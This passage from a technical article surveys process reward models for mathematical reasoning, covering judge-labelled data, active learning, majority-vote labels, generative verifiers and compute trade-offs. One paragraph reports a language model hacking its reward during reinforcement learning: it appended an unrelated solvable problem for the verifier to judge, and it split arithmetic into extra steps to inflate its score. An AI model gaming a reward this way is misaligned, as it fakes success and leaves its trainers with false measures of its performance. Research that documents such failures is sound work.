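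The first condition catches steps on which the model is uncertain, and the second catches steps on which the heads disagree, even if their average score is close to 0 or 1. If the heads gave the first three steps of the pen solution averages of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30, the program would send the solution to the judge because of step 3. If step 3 averaged 0.02 instead, and the heads hardly disagreed on any step, the program would skip the solution. Using both conditions worked better than using either alone. A weakness of the method is that it never sends the judge a mistake that the model scores as correct with full confidence.

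On a pool of 100,000 solutions, training on all the labels gave an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench. ActPRM reached the same score with half the labels, 3.3 points more than a randomly chosen half gave. With 62.5% of the labels, it reached 68.0. The team chose the method's two thresholds from twelve combinations by their scores on the same benchmark, which may slightly inflate its results, though most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

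They next applied the trained model to about 1.06 million new solutions. It marked 563,000 as uncertain, and the judge labelled those. Continued training on them raised F1 to 75.0, compared with 73.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues released. The two models tied at 65.5 on PRMBench, another error-finding test, which uses correct solutions with mistakes inserted.

To check that the selection helped, Duan and colleagues also trained on 256,000 solutions drawn at random from the uncertain ones and on 256,000 drawn from the whole pool, with the same judge. The uncertain solutions gave consistently better results. They also produced a higher training loss, which suggests they were harder for the model.

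### What the 6% is made of

Duan and colleagues estimate that their labels took 6% as many tokens as the labels behind Zhang and colleagues' model. Most of that reduction comes from using a judge, whose verdict is much shorter than a full set of completions. If QwQ-32B had labelled every solution in both of Duan and colleagues' pools, the labels would have taken about 11% as many tokens. Using active learning to select which solutions to label lowers the figure to 6%.

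The estimate also assumes that Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions for their released model. They describe starting with about 500,000 problems and six to eight solutions for each, or 3 to 4 million solutions in total. With 3 million solutions, the figure would be about 2% instead of 6%. The judge is more token-efficient on either count.

The comparison also involves two different judges. ActPRM's judge, QwQ-32B, scores 81.6 on ProcessBench, while the Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge used by Zhang and colleagues scores 61.2. ActPRM's 1.5-point lead may therefore come from better labels, better selection or both.

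### Accuracy or variety?

Duan and colleagues explain their results differently, concluding that the variety of problems matters more than the number of step labels. Their 100,000 solutions came from 100,000 different problems, and training on all of them gave 67.3, compared with 57.5 for PRM800K.

The paper describes PRM800K as 369,000 samples from 12,000 problems in one place and as 460,000 solutions to 7,500 problems in another. Lightman and colleagues report that the cleaned dataset has 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Some of the larger counts may treat several partial versions of one solution as separate samples. The 57.5 is also the paper's listed score for PURE-PRM-7B, a PRM800K model from another group. Duan and colleagues' own model trained on PRM800K scored 56.0.

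In step labels the two datasets are roughly the same size. At 8.8 steps per solution, 100,000 solutions have at most about 880,000 labelled steps, compared with 800,000 in PRM800K. So the comparison doesn't show a small dataset beating a large one. It does show that the same number of step labels can be worth ten points more, but variety is only one possible reason:

- NuminaMath includes problems harder than those in MATH, like the ones in half of ProcessBench.
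- A GPT-4 model wrote the PRM800K solutions, while a Qwen model wrote the new ones.
- PRM800K consists mostly of convincing wrong solutions, and its labellers could mark a step as negative for being unreasonable as well as for being wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' results are also evidence against variety as the main factor. At eight solutions per problem, their 860,000 solutions would cover at least 107,000 problems, yet the model trained on their judge's labels scored ten points below the one trained on PRM800K. Duan and colleagues used the same base model, about as many problems and far fewer solutions, and their model scored 21 points higher than Zhang and colleagues' judge-labelled one. The most obvious difference between the two studies is the judge. Yuan and colleagues found that, for models trained on outcome labels, adding solutions per problem helped more than adding problems.

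Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of accuracy in *ScalePRM*. They kept the problems, solutions and judge the same and changed only how many times the judge read each solution. They generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and had Qwen3-32B judge every solution either once or 16 times. With 16 verdicts, they took a majority vote on each step and trained on a verdict that matched the majority at every step.

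The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the judge's labels. A single verdict from the judge matched their labels on 76% of steps, and the vote matched on 89%. Using the vote's labels instead of single verdicts raised the ProcessBench F1 of a 14-billion-parameter model from 63.9 to 67.5. This is good evidence that label accuracy matters when quantity and variety stay fixed. But the 13-point increase in label accuracy raised F1 by only 3.6 points, much less than the gaps between datasets from different teams.

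The same experiment shows that a model can score well without many different problems. With 8,000 problems, fewer than PRM800K has, even single verdicts led to a higher score than PRM800K did. But the experiment's base model was larger and of a different kind, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. To test whether the number of problems matters, a team could have one judge label a single solution to each of 100,000 problems and eight solutions to each of 12,500, then train the same base model on each set separately.

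When Rahman and colleagues showed the judge the known answer, a single verdict led to an F1 of 66.4, better than a single verdict without the answer but worse than the vote. They found that the answer influenced the judge too much. The judge accepted flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and rejected sound steps when the final answer was wrong. Monte Carlo labels contain similar errors.

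### Can a model outgrow its judge?

A reward model that learns only from a judge's labels also learns the judge's mistakes, so the judge's own accuracy might seem to set a limit. Duan and colleagues call QwQ-32B's score an empirical upper bound for the models it labels data for. These are the ProcessBench scores of the two judges and of 7-billion-parameter models trained with their help:

| Judge | Judge's F1 | Training data | Trained model's F1 |
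|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 860,000 solutions | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 1.5 million after consensus filter | 66.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.6 | 100,000 solutions | 67.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.6 | 624,000 uncertain solutions | 75.0 |

The limit holds in the three rows where the labels come only from the judge. In the filtered row, the trained model beats the judge by five points because the Monte Carlo labels add information the judge lacks. The unsupervised model of Gadetsky and colleagues surpassed its judge without this extra information, probably because making the judgments consistent across many solutions removed some of the random error.

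Rahman and colleagues' majority vote over 16 readings was right only 89% of the time. If a judge were right 76% of the time and its mistakes were independent from one reading to the next, the vote would be right about 98% of the time, so the judge must repeat many of its mistakes. More readings reduce the random part of a judge's error but not the systematic part, just as more completions do for a Monte Carlo label.

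Systematic errors become serious on harder material. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to problems from recent mathematical Olympiads and similar contests. Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps. The test of finding the first error uses the same F1 as ProcessBench, and the scores are much lower:

| Model | ProcessBench | *Hard2Verify* |
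|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (judge) | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen process model, 7 billion | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen process model, 72 billion | 78.3 | 37.3 |

The weaker judges failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct. The judge that worked well enough for Zhang and colleagues would be almost useless for labeling such solutions. GPT-5 scored 69.7 and the open model gpt-oss-120B 60.6, so capable judges for this material existed by late 2025. Monte Carlo labels are hardly an alternative, because about 78% of the solutions answer open-ended questions, mostly proofs, with no known final answer to check a completion against.

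### The price of careful reading

Repeating verdicts to improve accuracy soon eliminates the judge's advantage in tokens. Rahman and colleagues used 16 verdicts per solution. If each were as long as QwQ-32B's, the 16 would take about 31,000 tokens, more than the 22,100 needed for eight completions per step. Rahman and colleagues needed about a million verdicts for 64,000 solutions, while Duan and colleagues labelled nearly ten times as many solutions with 624,000 verdicts.

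A smaller judge takes less compute per verdict. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge, the same size as the model they were training, Rahman and colleagues got an F1 of 61.8 from single verdicts and 65.1 from a vote over 16. The vote scored higher than a single verdict from the 32-billion-parameter judge, which got 63.9, but it takes seven times as many operations if the verdicts are equally long.

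Human labelling also takes more work than the size of the final training set suggests. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and trained on about 800,000 of those labels, after removing those used for quality control and those the labellers couldn't complete. Uesato and colleagues had two people label a fifth of their solutions to measure agreement, then discarded about 20% of the data because of unreliable annotators or ambiguous problems.

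In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), three human labellers agreed with one another 88% to 91% of the time on 116 samples. GPT-4 agreed with them 86% to 87% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another.

Reliable prices for human labels are hard to find. Lightman and colleagues call human feedback expensive but give no figure. Pandit and colleagues report that labeling 200 solutions took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, which is about two and a half hours per solution or 16 minutes per step. At an assumed rate of $50 an hour, each solution would cost $125, and 5,000 of them, the size of *Athena*'s filtered set, would cost $625,000. People should be able to label shorter solutions to easier problems much faster, but automatic labels also work best on those problems.

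## Verifiers that write out their checks

At these prices, a team can afford human labels only if a few thousand are enough. They may be enough for a *generative verifier*, a process reward model that writes out its reasoning about each step before judging it. On the pen solution, it might write that 42 ÷ 3 is 14, not 16, then mark step 3 incorrect. Most of the process reward models discussed so far are classifiers, which read a solution once and score each step.

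### A thousand written checks

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a generative verifier called ThinkPRM using about 8,000 of the human labels in PRM800K. The labels serve only to select the text the model learns from:

1. QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier release of the QwQ-32B judge, reads a PRM800K solution and writes a check of it, with a verdict on each step.
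2. A program keeps the check only if every verdict matches the human label. It also discards checks that break the required format or run past 4,096 tokens.
3. Once 1,000 checks have passed, a second reasoning model learns to write checks like them, by ordinary next-token prediction.

This works like a consensus filter but uses human labels instead of Monte Carlo labels. The 1,000 checks average 1,037 tokens and contain 8,099 step verdicts, 625 of which mark an error. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on them took 1.5 hours on one A100 processor. To score a new solution, the model writes a check, and a program then measures how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" than "no" when asked whether the solution is correct.

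For comparison, the team trained a classifier from the same base model on all of PRM800K, which they count as 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points of F1 on the two Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. ThinkPRM's training data was all mathematical, but it also led by 8 points when picking answers to physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, and by 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

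The last two leads are uncertain, partly because the test sets are small. The physics set has 86 questions and the programming set has 200 problems, so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems. If the two verifiers get different results on a fifth of the problems, the standard errors of the leads are about 5 and 3 points. The physics lead also comes from best-of-32, where the classifier's accuracy had dropped sharply.

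The F1 scores probably measure performance on an easier task than the ProcessBench F1 used so far. Khalifa and colleagues report that random guessing scores 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH. Guessing which of nine steps contains the first error would score well below 20, so the task is apparently only to classify whole solutions as correct or incorrect. The comparison with their own classifier still holds if both were evaluated on the same task, but ThinkPRM's scores of 87.3 and 85.7 can't be compared with the 78.3 of the best model that Zhang and colleagues trained.

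### What 8,000 labels can teach

The base models could already reason about mathematics, and much of what they lacked was the discipline to finish a check. Before training, they sometimes solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, repeated themselves, or ran out of tokens. The table gives F1 on OlympiadBench and the share of outputs from which the team could extract no valid verdict:

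| Base model | F1 before | Invalid before | F1 after | Invalid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

Changing the prompt produces part of the gain from training without any labels. Asking the 14-billion-parameter model for the position of the first wrong step raised its score from 72.8 to 77.7, about a third of the gain from training. On Omni-MATH, the new prompt produced half of the gain.

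Format and stopping explain only part of the gain. QwQ-32B-Preview gained more than 22 points while its share of invalid outputs almost doubled. Before training, the smallest model scored only 5.0 even though nearly half of its outputs were valid, so training must also have changed its verdicts. The 1,000 checks also contain about a million tokens of reasoning by a 32-billion-parameter model, which the smaller models learn to imitate. Counting only the 8,000 labels therefore understates how much training data ThinkPRM used.

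Step labels do matter for choosing which checks to train on. The team compared 65,000 checks that matched the human labels at every step with 128,000 that only had to reach the right verdict on the final answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier guided beam search clearly better when trained on the 65,000 than on the 128,000. This is good evidence that accurate step labels can outweigh twice as many outcome-filtered examples, at least for this kind of model. The original 1,000 checks were not enough to match the 65,000 on MATH500, although training on the 65,000 made the verifier somewhat worse outside mathematics.

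ThinkPRM was compared with a verifier trained on a large set of human labels, so the experiment compares two ways of using human labels, not a few good labels with many Monte Carlo ones. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo labels could replace the human ones in ThinkPRM's filter, but they don't test this. On Duan and colleagues' averages, labelling even 10,000 candidate solutions this way would take about 220 million tokens, roughly 1% of what a large Monte Carlo run uses. Completer bias would probably do less harm here than in ordinary training, since a wrong label usually causes the filter to reject a good check. A bad check gets through only if it makes the same mistake as the label.

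A later experiment separates the effect of the base model from that of the labels more cleanly. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained generative verifiers from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Their labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes each step of a proof in ordinary prose and as a line of Lean code, and the first line that fails marks the first wrong step. A second model call judges whether the mathematics or only the code was wrong. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotators.

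The verifier writes several checks of each proof, and reinforcement learning rewards those whose verdicts match the labels. The team ran the same training on PRM800K, with the same number of updates:

| Qwen3-4B | ProcessBench | *Hard2Verify* | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.3 | 37.1 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

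(The *Hard2Verify* column measures whether a verifier accepts the right solutions, not whether it finds the first error. IMO-GradingBench does the same for proofs of Olympiad problems.)

The untrained model scored 74.3 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 73.5 of Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter classifier, which was trained on a large set of filtered labels. So a reasoning model that writes out its checks can match such a classifier without any step labels. Training on human labels still added almost nine points, so the model learned something from them that it had not gotten from a good prompt.

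Which labels help depends on the test. The Lean labels barely changed the ProcessBench score but gave the best results on proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this is mostly because Lean rejects a true step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench often accepts it. They haven't tested this explanation. The Lean labels are also noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps labelled as errors, from the two most common kinds of mathematical mistake, and judged 26 of them sound.

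### More readings instead of known answers

Checking against human labels or Lean isn't the only way to select good written checks. The majority vote in *ScalePRM* needs neither. The 14-billion-parameter model described earlier outputs only a verdict for each step, but Rahman and colleagues also trained a version that first writes its reasons. These are their ProcessBench scores:

| Source of the training checks | Verdicts only | Written reasons |
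|---|---|---|
| One reading | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One reading with the known answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Vote over 16 readings | 67.5 | 65.7 |

So more readings can also replace the known answer when a model writes out its reasons. But writing out the reasons lowered the score every time. This may be because the base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is not a reasoning model. The advantage of a generative verifier probably depends on whether its base model can already check its work.

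The order reversed in reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each version's overall yes-or-no verdict as the reward. Average accuracy on six sets of problems was 47.4% with the version that writes out its reasons, 44.1% with the version that gives only verdicts, and 43.9% when the reward came from checking final answers against the known ones. The version that writes out its reasons led on all six sets, though two of them have only 30 problems each. ProcessBench therefore seems to be a poor guide to which verifier makes the better reward.

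The verifier that wrote out its checks was as open to reward hacking as the others. Without strict rules on format, the language model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The verifier judged the added problem instead of the original, and rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the reward included the share of steps marked correct, the language model split simple arithmetic into more steps, which lengthened one solution from 19 steps to 39.

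### From labelling cost to running cost

A generative verifier needs fewer labels, but it must write a new check for every solution it scores. ThinkPRM's checks are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, while a classifier needs only a single pass over the solution. Khalifa and colleagues argue that the gains justify the extra compute, but they don't compare ThinkPRM with the classifier at equal compute.

A rough break-even point is easy to calculate, although none of these papers does so. Let $L$ be the number of tokens a labelling run takes, $v$ the tokens in one written check and $N$ the number of candidates per problem. The checks have used as many tokens as the labels after

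$$\frac{L}{vN}$$

problems. Both kinds of verifier have to read the solution, so that part cancels out. The completions for the 860,000 solutions of Zhang and colleagues took an estimated 1.9 × 10¹⁰ tokens. At 3,000 tokens per check, that equals about 6 million checks, or best-of-64 on about 100,000 problems.

The break-even point comes much sooner if the classifier's labels are cheaper:

| Labels for the classifier | Tokens | Equivalent checks | Problems at best-of-64 |
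|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 860,000 solutions | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 6.3 million | 99,000 |
| QwQ-32B verdicts, 624,000 solutions | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 400,000 | 6,300 |
| Contrastive mutual information, at 2% of Monte Carlo | 3.8 × 10⁸ | 130,000 | 2,000 |

The last row counts only the tokens that Lee and colleagues' method generates. The method's labelling time is 16% of the Monte Carlo time, and using that instead puts the break-even point at about 16,000 problems.

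All these figures depend on model size. If a 7-billion-parameter completer made the Monte Carlo labels, a 14-billion-parameter verifier would use as many operations as the labeling after about 50,000 problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier after about 460,000. Check length matters as much. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report a limit of 6,656 tokens per response but no average. If every check were that long, the token break-even in the first row would fall to about 45,000 problems.

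Search and reinforcement learning use checks faster than best-of-N does. A beam search with 16 beams and 20 steps needs at least 320 checks per problem. Rahman and colleagues generated 16 solutions to each of 256 problems per training step, which requires 4,096 checks. At 3,000 tokens each, these checks would match the large Monte Carlo run in about 1,500 training steps, though checks from their non-reasoning model are probably shorter.

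### Is a written check worth its tokens?

The break-even point says when a generative verifier becomes more expensive, which is acceptable if its answers are better. But the tokens spent on checks could also pay for more candidate solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses at equal compute. If a problem gets $S$ solutions and each gets $V$ checks, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the total compute in units of one solution is

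$$S(1 + \lambda V)$$

For a 625-token solution and a 3,000-token check, $\lambda$ is 4.8. If the generator and verifier are the same size, generating 64 solutions and checking each once takes as much compute as generating about 370 solutions without checking them.

In the study's main test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o, judged its own solutions to MATH problems. This method needed eight times as much compute as majority voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to improve on it by 3.8%. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, it needed 4 times as much compute to match majority voting and 16 times as much to improve on it by 2.5%. Majority voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions in the Llama test, so checks were the better use of compute only once more solutions no longer helped. Checks helped most on the hardest problems.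 The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy.

A cheap classifier can also be combined with voting. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters and measured what it takes to check 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem:

| | Operations | Time on one H100 |
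|---|---|---|
| Writing the 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Classifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
| Generative verifier, 32 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds* |

*For two checks of each solution. The operations are for one.

The generative verifier takes about 76 times as many operations as the classifier, but it is also about 21 times larger, so model size explains most of that ratio. The difference in running time is much larger because generating text is slow. The classifier alone picked the right answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for majority voting. Combining its scores with the vote raised accuracy to 69.1% with 2% more compute. This combination beat the generative verifier at any compute limit below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, slightly more than it takes to write the 32 solutions. Above that, the generative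 verifier did better.

Both of these studies used verifiers that judge whole solutions, so they provide little evidence about the value of finding the wrong step. A team that needs step scores for many solutions could also have a generative verifier label a training set once and train a classifier on those labels, much as Duan and colleagues did with QwQ-32B. At 3,000 tokens per check, labelling 100,000 solutions would take 300 million tokens, less than 2% of the large Monte Carlo run, and the classifier would then need only a single pass for each later solution. It is not yet known whether a classifier trained this way would keep ThinkPRM's advantage outside mathematics.
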